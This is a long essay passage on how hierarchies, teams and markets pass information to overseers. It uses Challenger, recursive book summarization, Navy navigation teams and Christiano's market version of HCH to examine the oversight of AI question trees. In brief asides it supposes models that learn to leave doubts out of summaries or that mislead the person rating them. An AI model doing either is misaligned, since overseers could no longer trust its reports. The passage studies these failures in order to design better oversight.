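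Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a motor was ready. That night the managers found themselves trying, unsuccessfully, to prove that it would fail.

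When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Mulloy's boss asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Mulloy phoned Aldrich later that night to say that rough seas might keep ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings. He later told the Commission that the O-rings were a Level III issue, which his level had resolved. At five in the morning he and his boss told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and passed nothing on to Aldrich or Moore.

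A second warning lost its meaning on the way up. Rockwell, another contractor, worried that ice on the launch pad made launching unsafe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, Moore knew that Rockwell had commented, but not that the comment was about whether the shuttle was safe to fly.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas and the launch director both said they would have acted differently. They said so after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else, but they would at least have found it difficult to ignore a contractor's engineers who recommended against launching.

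### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

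The record of the shuttle itself could not settle the question. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

so the 24 successes before Challenger were about what the engineers should have expected too. Other rockets were more informative. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that even with great care 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

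Optimism about the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger, didn't simply increase with rank. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, but the NASA managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were much closer to the engines than the consultant was, but they also had a product to defend.

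Feynman suggests two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they and their engineers had almost completely failed to communicate.

### Hiding a risk or getting used to it

The Commission's own explanation was closer to suppression. It concluded that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In July 1985, after finding that an O-ring in one joint had never sealed, Mulloy had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal notice that project staff must address a problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Aldrich and Moore knew nothing about it, although the Commission points out that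 NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to Level II.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that honest people who followed the rules gradually came to accept the risk. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and similar damage on later flights then seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

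Feynman had noticed the same habit. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, but on one flight hot gas ate a third of the way to an O-ring's center. In experiments, cutting a ring didn't make it fail until the cut reached the center, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

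The written record gives Vaughan some support. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good backup seal in one type of joint the most critical problem, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. So headquarters received much of the evidence, along with reassurance about the risk.

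*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, goes further and argues that the Commission oversimplified what happened. In this account, Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joints were safe and told their superiors so. Two Marshall engineers had objected to the design in the late 1970s, and one of them, Leon Ray, later said he had felt free to phone anyone. Managers overruled them mainly because the motor kept passing its full test firings. If that is right, better communication would not have helped much, because the managers had heard the objections and weighed the evidence differently.

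Getting used to the damage seems to explain the years before the accident better than concealment does. It explains the last night less well, because Boisjoly and his colleague had not got used to the damage, and their managers changed position soon after an important customer objected. Keeping the launch constraint from Level II is also hard to describe as following the rules. Both accounts are probably partly true, and the difference matters for amplification. If training leaves copies of an assistant with no careers or office politics, it removes most motives for concealment. But a copy could still read that earlier workers accepted a small anomaly and then accept a slightly larger one.

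### Williamson's model of control loss

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a simple model of how hierarchies lose information and control. If each level passes on a fraction a of what matters, n levels pass on

aⁿ

With a = 0.9 and six levels, the formula gives about 0.53, so almost half of what matters is lost before it reaches the top. Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow without limit. The formula has the same form as Laplace's product for a chain of witnesses, but it measures how much of a message survives, while Laplace's measures the chance that no witness has made the message false.

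Six levels is realistic. A chart in the records of the Presidential Commission lists seven boards that reviewed the boosters before each flight, from the contractor's own board to Moore's, so a concern had to go through six handovers to reach the last one. According to the same chart, nobody expressed concern about O-ring erosion during the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

That is much worse than 53%, and it shows that losses can be very uneven, which the model leaves out. Thiokol's written certification of 9 January did not mention the O-ring problems, so the levels above had nothing to pass on. When one level passes on nothing, the whole product is zero, however careful the other levels are.

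The model also treats important information as a quantity, regardless of which parts are lost. In practice, people tend to drop the doubts from a report before they drop its conclusion. If Mulloy had given Lucas a faithful account of 90% of the conference call, and the missing 10% was that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, Lucas would still have had the wrong idea.

A report also has to leave out some of the work it describes. Moore could not have read every engineer's notes on every part of the shuttle, and the levels below him existed partly so that he didn't have to. But whoever shortens a report may not know which details the person at the top will need. The model also doesn't allow the obvious remedies, which are for the person at the top to ask questions or hear the same news from someone else.

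### Summaries of summaries

A team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano built a hierarchy of reports out of language models when it trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the novels they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words.

The system worked like this:

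1. A program cut the book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarized each section in at most 128 tokens. It could also see its summaries of the sections just before, but not the original text of those sections.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarized the result.
4. The same model went on summarizing summaries until only one was left, usually three levels above the section summaries.

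The final summary could be at most 384 tokens long, so a typical book of 120,000 tokens shrank by a factor of more than 300.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of its summaries, and it learned to produce the kind they preferred. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours, and writing the summary took another hour. That was over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree, which required reading only a short passage or a set of summaries.

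Wu and colleagues describe the project as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It was a much more realistic test than the toy problems of 2018 because people judged the answers. But the project left out distillation, since the system never learned to go directly from a book to its summary. A program divided each book, so nobody had to work out a good way to split the question.

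For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often contained many of the right events but read like a list. Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than the model's work on any of the separate tasks in the tree, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate on the way up.

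### What the lower levels didn't know

In *Pride and Prejudice* a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance, but the model, working from one short passage, reported a marriage proposal. A careful person who had read only that passage might have made the same mistake.

Other errors arose because a worker on one section couldn't tell what would matter later. A small detail in chapter 2 of a mystery may identify the murderer in chapter 30. A writer can show two characters slowly falling in love, or coming to resent each other, through dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. The book summary could then miss the main theme even if every section summary was reasonable, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president.

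The models also made plenty of mistakes for less interesting reasons. They mixed up characters, misread flashbacks and gave too much weight to the beginnings of books. When summarizing a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, one model added characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel.

The people who judged the summaries could not easily correct such errors at the higher levels. Wu and colleagues told them to compare each summary with the model's input, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. If a section summary wrongly mentioned a marriage proposal, a chapter summary that repeated it would count as accurate, and training would reward it. The judges also agreed less about which summary was better when the input summaries were less coherent. This may help explain why training on the whole tree worked no better than training on the first part of each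 book, although Wu and colleagues were not sure why and couldn't rule out a bug.

They also measured how much was lost in the last step by having another model answer questions about the books using only the summaries. Its score for matching the correct answers was 18.5 with the final summary of each book and 21.0 with the longer set of summaries one level down.

Even rewriting a text without shortening it can change it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly translated texts. Distortion built up along the chain, and how much depended on the languages and on how complicated the chain was. Better prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. So an overseer should worry about every unnecessary handover, including those where a worker only passes on what it received.

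### Motives, rank and compression

Several things kept the warning about Challenger from reaching the top. Thiokol's managers had a customer to please, Marshall's managers decided the matter should be settled at their level, and Boisjoly had accepted that the decision belonged to management. The model that misread *Pride and Prejudice* had to shorten a passage without access to the rest of the chapter or information about what readers would want to know, but it was not under pressure from a customer or a boss.

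So copies may be better than people at passing on bad news, but no better at recognizing it. Mulloy's call to Aldrich shows both failures. He may have had reasons not to reopen an argument he had just won. But he also classed the O-rings as something Aldrich didn't need to hear about, and a copy with no ambitions could do the same if its instructions told it to report only unresolved problems.

Training could also give copies something that works like a motive. If people prefer clear, confident summaries to heavily qualified ones, a model trained on their preferences might learn to leave out doubts, with much the same effect on the level above as if it were trying to please a customer. Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking for uncertainty in brackets, such as "[maybe]". However, a short summary of 12 section summaries has little room for brackets, so whoever designs the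 tree may have to require each level to pass doubts up to the next.

### Letting the top read the source

The simplest remedy is to let the person at the top look at the original. Wu and colleagues considered letting the people who judged summaries consult the book when the summaries below were confusing or contradictory. They dropped the idea partly because their models could take in so little text. Leading models can now read a whole novel at once, so summarizing one no longer requires a tree of summaries, but the problem remains for much larger collections of documents.

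Recursive language models, the relative of iterated amplification discussed earlier, give the top level this kind of access. The root model can search the complete input and open any passage itself. In the original 2025 tests, these systems handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model could take in on its own. A root model that doubted the reported marriage proposal could look up the passage and read the next page, without waiting for another worker to decide that page mattered.

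An overseer with a thousand subanswers can check only a few of them, and she has no reason to doubt a false one that sounds plausible. Searching the original text also works better for facts than for themes. A model can search a novel for the word "hand", but no single word will find the forty small remarks that show two people falling in love.

The source also has to contain the information. The paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems. To learn about them, Aldrich would have needed access to the engineers and a reason to call them.

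### Sending questions back down

An overseer can also tell the workers below what she wants to know. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding a question about the book to every step of the tree. Each worker looked for an answer and, if it found none, summarized whatever was relevant in its text. The final text contained correct answers to 29 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 10 when the tree produced ordinary summaries. The sample was small, the researchers judged the answers themselves, and some of the questions seemed to be about a different book. Still, the models and books were the same in both cases, so the improvement suggests that much of the loss had come from workers not knowing what the overseer would need.

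The drawback was that the system had to rerun the whole tree for each new question, which meant more than 220 summaries for a typical book. An overseer who can tell which branch is likely to hold the answer could rerun only that branch.

The warning about Challenger began with a question from above. Around one o'clock on the afternoon before the launch, a manager at Marshall asked a colleague from Thiokol whether the company was worried about the cold. The colleague phoned Utah, and within two hours the engineers were meeting. At about the same time, NASA's managers asked everyone involved in the launch to report any constraints, and heard nothing about the boosters. The specific question led people to report a danger that the general request had not turned up. But to ask it, a person has to know something about the problem already, as the Marshall manager did. He knew that Thiokol had raised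 the effects of cold after a flight the year before.

### A second way up

If one chain of reports is unreliable, the top can set up others. Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of surviving each of six handovers, so that it reaches the top 53% of the time. With three independent chains, the chance that at least one delivers it is

1 − 0.47³ ≈ 0.90

NASA had other channels, and Aldrich told the Commission about several that could have alerted him:

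| Channel | Why it failed to warn Aldrich |
|---|---|
| Formal log of problems on earlier flights | Marshall's booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly |
| Briefings to headquarters in 1985 | They bypassed Aldrich's office |
| Spending on new rocket casings to test the joints | Marshall arranged the budget directly with headquarters |

There was also a task force of engineers who were testing the joints, but it did not report to Level II either.

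These channels were far from independent. The log and the readiness reviews both relied on the booster project's judgment that some erosion was acceptable, so when that judgment was wrong, both failed. The others failed because nobody had connected them to the person who needed the warning. An overseer who sets up a second chain should therefore staff it with workers who haven't seen the first chain's conclusions, and have it report directly to her.

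A second chain is easy to arrange for book summaries. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between sections changed the summaries considerably. An overseer could run the tree three times with different boundaries and read the original wherever the summaries disagreed. A worker whose new section included enough of the chapter would see that the gentleman only wanted to dance.

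## How a ship's navigation team fixes its position

The people who failed to pass on the warning about Challenger mostly worked in different places and learned of one another's work through reports. The navigation team on the bridge of a Navy ship hands information from one person to the next every few minutes. The team makes many mistakes but catches nearly all of them.

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at a Navy research laboratory in San Diego, began studying such teams in 1984. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he says he set out to study how individual sailors think. After his first period at sea, he decided to treat the whole team and its instruments as a single system that thinks. This approach is now known as distributed cognition. He gave the ship and crew false names but transcribed their speech from recordings.

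### One fix

In open water one person can do the navigating. Near land the ship needs its position too often for that, and a team of up to ten people takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarize how the team on Hutchins's ship, the "Palau", fixed its position about every three minutes in San Diego harbor:

1. On a signal over the telephone circuit, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks. Each reads a landmark's direction, or bearing, from a scale driven by the gyrocompass, which points to true north without using magnetism.
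2. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the depth on the chart.
4. The plotter works out where the ship should be at the next fix and chooses landmarks that will be visible from there.

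Nobody carries out the whole computation. The plotter knows where the ship is without having looked at a landmark, and the sailors who sight the landmarks don't know the ship's position until someone tells them. No one does the trigonometry that finding a position from bearings would normally require, because the chart lets the team draw lines instead, which people find much easier.

A fix can be described as a question tree with three leaves, one for each bearing, and an overseer who chooses her next questions based on the last answer. Isolated workers could produce a fix, because a sailor can take one bearing without knowing the other two. But the sailors weren't isolated, and this helped them when an instrument failed.

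### When the gyrocompass failed

One day the Palau's engineering plant broke down as the ship was entering harbor, and the team lost its gyrocompass. The sailors at the sights could now measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, someone had to add three more numbers:

true bearing = angle from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation

The heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. Suppose the compass heading is 20°, the deviation 3° and the variation 14°. Landmarks at 40°, 115° and 310° from the bow then have true bearings of 77°, 152° and 347°. Calculating the three bearings separately takes nine additions. Heading, deviation and variation add up to 37° for every landmark, so a team that calculates this sum once needs only five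 additions, which two people can share.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically through different calculations and ways of sharing them before it settled on a stable arrangement, one that a designer might hope to produce. The team worked out some of this arrangement consciously, but the division of the arithmetic came about as each person adapted to what seemed to need doing at his own post. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

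We can accept this without imagining that an organization has ideas. Suppose the recorder sees the plotter falling behind and starts adding the 37° to each bearing before he reads it out. The plotter then stops adding it. Neither has to realize that they have reorganized the calculation. Kitcher's chemists also divided their labor well without anyone planning it, but they were responding to a prize rather than, like the sailors, to what they could see and hear of one another's work.

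Workers in HCH can't adapt in this way. Three workers correcting one bearing each would all add the same three numbers, because they couldn't see each other's work. The person who split the question could send them the total instead, but she would have to think of that herself. Agents that exchange messages could in principle reorganize as the sailors did.

### What the cockpit remembers

Instruments can also hold information that people would otherwise have to remember. Before an airliner lands, the crew extends wing panels called flaps and slats so that it can fly slowly. If the plane slows too much before they extend, it may stall and lose height. The safe speeds depend on the plane's weight, so the pilots need a new set for each landing.

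In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins describes how the two pilots of an MD-80 airliner handle this. He drew on more than 100 flights that he had observed from the cockpits of various airliners. Around half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from the fuel panel. If it is 121,600 pounds, he opens a booklet of speed cards at the one for 122,000 and puts it where both pilots can see it. He reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four markers to the right places around his own airspeed dial:

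| Marker | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with flaps and slats retracted |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with only the slats extended |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats extended and flaps at 15° |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with flaps at 40° |

When the needle nears the first marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the slats. The other pilot checks that the speed is right and moves the handle. On the final approach, a fifth marker shows the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose that width only to keep the dial readable. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out something like "plus four, seven down", meaning the plane is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. This lets the other pilot keep his eyes on the approach.

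Hutchins argues that the markers let pilots compare two positions on a dial instead of recalling a number, without improving anyone's memory. The marker stays at 227 even if a pilot forgets the number while talking to air traffic control. In Simon's terms, the marker is a stable subassembly, which survives the interruption.

The speeds end up on a card, in speech, on two dials and perhaps in two memories. This gives the pilots many chances to notice that one of them has misheard a number or set a marker wrongly. But the speeds all come from the same card. If the first pilot opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds by mistake, the dials will agree with each other and show speeds that are too low. To catch this, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the fuel panel a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds look wrong for such a heavy plane. Copies of an assistant that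 all rely on one mistaken subanswer will agree for the same reason.

### How sailors catch one another's mistakes

For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught virtually all the errors themselves, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many there had been. According to them, to catch an error a person needs access to it, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, spare attention and a suitable perspective.

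The sailors have access because they work within sight or hearing of one another, and each seems to feel responsible for any part of the job he can help with. Suppose four people hear a wrong bearing and each has an even chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, all four miss it 6% of the time. If they are so busy that each has only a 20% chance, all four miss it 41% of the time. Errors are therefore more likely to go unnoticed at hard moments, when stress also causes more of them.

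A sailor on the navigation team hears a wrong number even if he isn't looking for one. In HCH, each worker sees only her own part, so nobody overhears anyone else's work. The agents in Anthropic's research system can see one another's work through shared files, but an agent has to decide to open a file, and may have no reason to open the one with the mistake in it.

The chart is a shared record that everyone around it can check. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but they will cross even if one is wrong, so the team draws three. The three lines normally form a small triangle, and a mistake in any of them makes the triangle bigger. Misreading a bearing by 5° when the landmark is two nautical miles away makes the line miss the ship by about 350 yards.

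Even a compass that is wrong by the same amount for all three landmarks will usually enlarge the triangle. But if the ship lies on the circle that passes through all three, the lines still meet at a single point, just the wrong one. A good choice of landmarks therefore helps the team detect a shared error that a vote would not reveal.

An overseer can copy this without a shared record by asking for more answers than she needs. To estimate how many people would use a new transit system, she could ask one worker to add up the passengers on each route and another to add up the travelers from each neighborhood. If the totals differ, she knows something is wrong, but not which worker made the mistake. The check uses up one of her questions, and it works only when she can find two answers that must be consistent with each other.

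Shared records can also spread mistakes, because everyone may rely on the same wrong entry. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and was surprised to find that more communication isn't always better. Similarly, Zollman's simulated scientists found the truth more often when they shared results with fewer colleagues.

### Careers, perspectives and evaluators

Sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting, which is the same order in which data passes through the team. Whoever receives a wrong number has therefore usually done the job that produced it. This helps the team catch errors, though apparently nobody arranged it for that purpose.

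In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbor at noon, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by four. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbor. If the ship is 12 miles out and makes 10 knots, this puts the turning point 40 miles from the harbor, and the trip back alone would take four hours. The right answer is to go x miles farther, where

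x + (x + 12) = 40

so x is 14. A more experienced sailor saw the mark on the chart and objected at once. He could also see which method the novice had used, and so could tell him where it had gone wrong.

In HCH, the overseer knows every worker's job but has no more experience than the workers, whereas the experienced sailor knew what the novice still had to learn. Like a sailor, the assistant X in iterated amplification moves from easy questions to hard ones, but the person who asks X a question hasn't done X's earlier work and may not know how X reaches its answers.

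Perspective matters because people who use the same number for different purposes notice different mistakes. A sailor at the sights can treat a bearing as just three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to turn it into a direction on the chart, where an absurd reading is obvious. Seifert and Hutchins suggest a full 360-degree display at the sights, so that the sailors there would think about directions and catch more of their own mistakes. But they warn that someone who expects a particular reading may be more likely to see it.

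Factored cognition involves the same trade-off. A worker who knows only her own subquestion can't adjust her answer to fit the others, but she also can't tell when it makes no sense in context. The model that reported a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* was in this position. The ship gets some of the benefits of both independence and context by having one person read the number and another interpret it, and copies can divide the work in the same way.

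Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and compares their results with what he can see outside. He could prevent some errors by helping with the work, but he would then have less attention for catching the rest. A developer could similarly give one agent access to a team's files and have it do nothing but check the team's work. In HCH, an evaluator would see only what the overseer chose to include in the question, so the overseer could easily leave out the part she was wrong about.

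Distillation removes most of these opportunities, because X gives only an answer, with nothing like the lines on a chart for others to inspect. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the grounding of the Royal Majesty, warns that automating work on the bridge similarly creates new kinds of error and delays the chance to notice them.

### Evidence from a few ships

Hutchins's well-documented example is enough to show that a team can compute something reliably even though no member does the whole computation and many of them make mistakes. The gyrocompass failure likewise shows that a good division of labor can arise without a designer, but a single incident can't show how often this happens or how often teams settle on a bad one.

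Seifert and Hutchins studied how teams caught errors on more than one ship, though they made audio recordings on only two and video recordings on a third. All the teams they observed worked satisfactorily, so we don't know whether members of less successful teams overheard one another just as much. They didn't compare teams with and without a particular safeguard, and they knew of no way to measure the trade-offs. Their count would also leave out any error that neither the team nor the researchers noticed.

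Hutchins's account seems to describe ordinary practice. In an online discussion of his *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner said it matched what he had seen on Navy ships from 1972 to 1987. He added that a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a check and a backup. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that ships had safeguards beyond those on the bridge.

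It is harder to say how much carries over to language models. *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* describes Hutchins's later work on the hypothesis that the team adapts well partly because of how navigators use their bodies. If so, agents that exchange only text will lack some of what made the sailors reliable.

Navigation is also a routine task, and people have developed tools and methods for it over many centuries. In the review symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour anticipates the objection that producing new knowledge must be very different. He replies that historians of science have found much the same pattern in great discoveries, which also depended on groups and their instruments. That may be true, but a crew that calculates its position every three minutes is weak evidence about how a group would handle a question nobody has answered before.

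### Computing without knowing

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts most of Hutchins's account and applies it to science. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he argues that when someone multiplies 456 by 789 on paper, the person and the paper do the multiplication together. The person supplies the rules and the products of single digits, and the paper holds the rest. He thinks it is a mistake to ask who is gathering the data at a particle accelerator, because the machines and the staff gather it together.

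But Giere denies that such a system has to be a knower. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied large physics experiments and concluded that the experiment itself replaces the individual as the knower. She was tempted to credit it with a kind of consciousness. Giere thinks we can avoid this by saying "it has been scientifically established that p", which doesn't mention a knower. Individuals can't produce the result alone, but they can still come to know it. His later *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* keeps people at the center of scientific cognition while allowing that this cognition extends beyond them.

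One objection to Giere is that if a team can compute, correct its mistakes and reorganize itself when an instrument fails, it is not obvious why it can't also know something. *Cognición distribuida* (Consiglio and Martínez Manrique, 2021) reconsiders Giere's reluctance to extend mental properties to distributed systems and presents two recent attempts to say when doing so is reasonable. Giere can answer that saying the team "knows" adds nothing to the explanation, because we can explain how the Palau's team finds its position by describing its members, tools and organization. The plotter can know the position by reading the chart.

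Giere's view works well for the ship because the plotter understands what the lines mean and can check them. It also lets us say that a question tree has computed an answer without deciding whether the tree knows anything. But if nobody can understand or check that answer, the view leaves open whether any individual knows it.

Giere suggests judging a cognitive system by testing how well it does its job. A navigation team can do this every few minutes, since each new fix should agree with the ship's course and speed since the last one. A city that builds the transit system an overseer recommends has no such regular test, and will never see how the rejected design would have performed.

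## The price of tin and markets in place of hierarchy

The sailors on the Palau could adjust to one another because they were within earshot, whereas people in a market use prices to adjust to others they will never meet. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority could coordinate people as well as prices do, using tin as his main example.

When a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for it, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A factory that makes cans then has a reason to use thinner plating or another metal, even if nobody there knows what happened or where. Demand for the other metal rises too, so its users also economize, and the adjustment spreads. Perhaps only a handful of people know the cause, while tens of thousands use less tin. Hayek compares the people who use less to an engineer who watches the hands of a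 few dials.

### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek thought that planners overlook knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper makes his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office can't collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter to the decision. The facts also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide, and that prices tell him most of what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

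An overseer who has to frame every subquestion will learn about spare space on Thursday's ship only if she thinks to ask about it. She could ask workers to report anything important, but NASA's general request for launch constraints turned up nothing about Challenger's boosters. In a market, the shipper offers the space without being asked because he wants the money.

The argument applies less well to HCH, where every worker is a copy of the same person and nobody starts with local knowledge. Knowledge becomes scattered only when copies look at different things, such as the records of different cities. Hayek also granted that a group of well-chosen experts may be the best source of scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. A transit plan needs both scientific and local knowledge. Engineers know how much weight a bridge can carry, but a local shopkeeper may be the only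 one who knows that delivery vans block the proposed bus lane every morning.

### Why firms give orders

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why, if prices coordinate people so well, so much work takes place inside firms, where a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to. His answer was that using prices is costly. Buyers and sellers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what she will want done.

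An overseer usually can't write a contract for her second subquestion in advance, because she chooses it after reading the answer to the first.

Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, argued that modern industrial societies are better described as organizational economies than as market economies. Conversable Economist's *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) quotes his observation that most of the actors in a modern economy are employees. Simon thought that large organizations are often highly effective even though the profit motive operates in them only indirectly. He attributed much of this effectiveness to authority, coordination and employees' identification with the organization.

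This is good evidence that hierarchies can work without internal prices. But firms also buy and sell in markets, and Coase points out that people can go back to the open market if a firm coordinates them badly. A question tree has no competing market unless somebody builds one.

### Problems that travel up

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, gives a different reason for hierarchy. Workers run into common and rare problems, and learning to solve either kind takes effort. When it is hard to tell who can solve a problem, production workers should learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to specialists, who learn the rarer ones. If it were easy to tell, workers could send each problem straight to someone who could solve it.

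Suppose N workers each meet one problem a day and can solve a share F of them. If a specialist needs a fraction h of a day for each problem she receives, the firm needs

N(1 − F)h

specialists. With 100 workers who solve 90% of their problems, and h = 0.1, one specialist is enough. The firm teaches the rare problems to one person instead of a hundred. If the workers can solve only 60%, it needs four specialists.

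This differs from a question tree in several ways:

| | Garicano's hierarchy | Question tree |
|---|---|---|
| Where a problem starts | With a worker at the bottom | With the overseer at the top |
| What moves between levels | Whole problems go up when a worker can't solve them | Parts of the question go down, and answers come up |
| Who knows most | Specialists higher up | Nobody in HCH; perhaps the assistant in iterated amplification |
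| What the top works on | Exceptions | Every question |

Garicano's arrangement saves the time of the people at the top, but it depends on workers recognizing which problems they can't solve. A language model that gives a confident wrong answer doesn't pass the problem up. There is also less reason to keep rare knowledge at the top when a developer can train an assistant once and copy it. The arrangement could still save money if a cheap model handled routine questions and passed the others to an expensive one.

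There is some evidence that such hierarchies help people. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that they raise the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They fitted a model of this kind to data on lawyers' earnings and organization, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

### Betting on what a person would say

Christiano has also described a version of HCH that replaces the copies with a market. For each question, the market predicts what a particular person would say after consulting that same market. To decide which of two transit designs is better, for example, she could look up the market's predictions about cost and noise. Traders on the main question try to predict her choice, while traders on the noise question try to predict what she would say about noise after consulting the market on even smaller questions.

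Somebody has to ask her a question now and then to settle the bets. The organizers could choose one question in 100 at random, pay out according to her answer, and cancel the bets on the rest. Because traders don't know which question will be chosen, they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

Christiano's intuition is that such a market probably wouldn't match its participants' abilities. One plausible reason is that traders make money by predicting the person's judgment, whether or not it is right. Suppose a trader knows that new lanes attract traffic, but the person believes they relieve congestion. His knowledge earns him nothing unless she asks a question whose answer would change her mind. Christiano was more hopeful about a version that trains a system to give the answer she would rate most highly after consulting it. That system could use everything it knows to earn a high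 rating, though it might do so by misleading her.

The market's prediction can also influence the answer it predicts. If she asks the main question, sees a price of 0.9 for the first design and defers to the market, the traders win even if nobody has examined the design. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language-model agents forecast an asset's price over 50 steps, and their forecasts likewise determined the price. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, reports that the outcomes ranged from prices at the asset's underlying value to speculative bubbles. In a 2025 experiment that he cites, language-model traders kept prices close to that value, while people in the same kind of market consistently produced bubbles. The person in Christiano's market could reduce the danger by asking only about parts of the question.

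### Half the answer each

Plott and Sunder (1983) ran the most famous laboratory test of whether markets pool scattered information, reported in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. In each period, one of three states, x, y or z, was true. If it was x, half the student traders learned that it wasn't y and the other half that it wasn't z, so they could identify the state only by combining what they knew. They then bought and sold certificates whose value depended on the state.

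| What they traded | Did prices reflect the pooled information? |
|---|---|
| One certificate, worth different amounts to different traders | Hardly at all |
| One certificate, worth the same to everyone | Yes |
| Three certificates, each paying out in only one state | Yes |

In the first of the 11 markets, a certificate paid some traders 70 francs in state x and 300 in state z, and paid the others 230 in x and 60 in z. Nobody knew what it paid anyone else. A bid of 200 could therefore come from a trader who expected z or from one who expected x. Plott and Sunder suspected that a market pools information only if traders can tell why others are buying. Copies of one assistant with the same payoffs would meet this condition.

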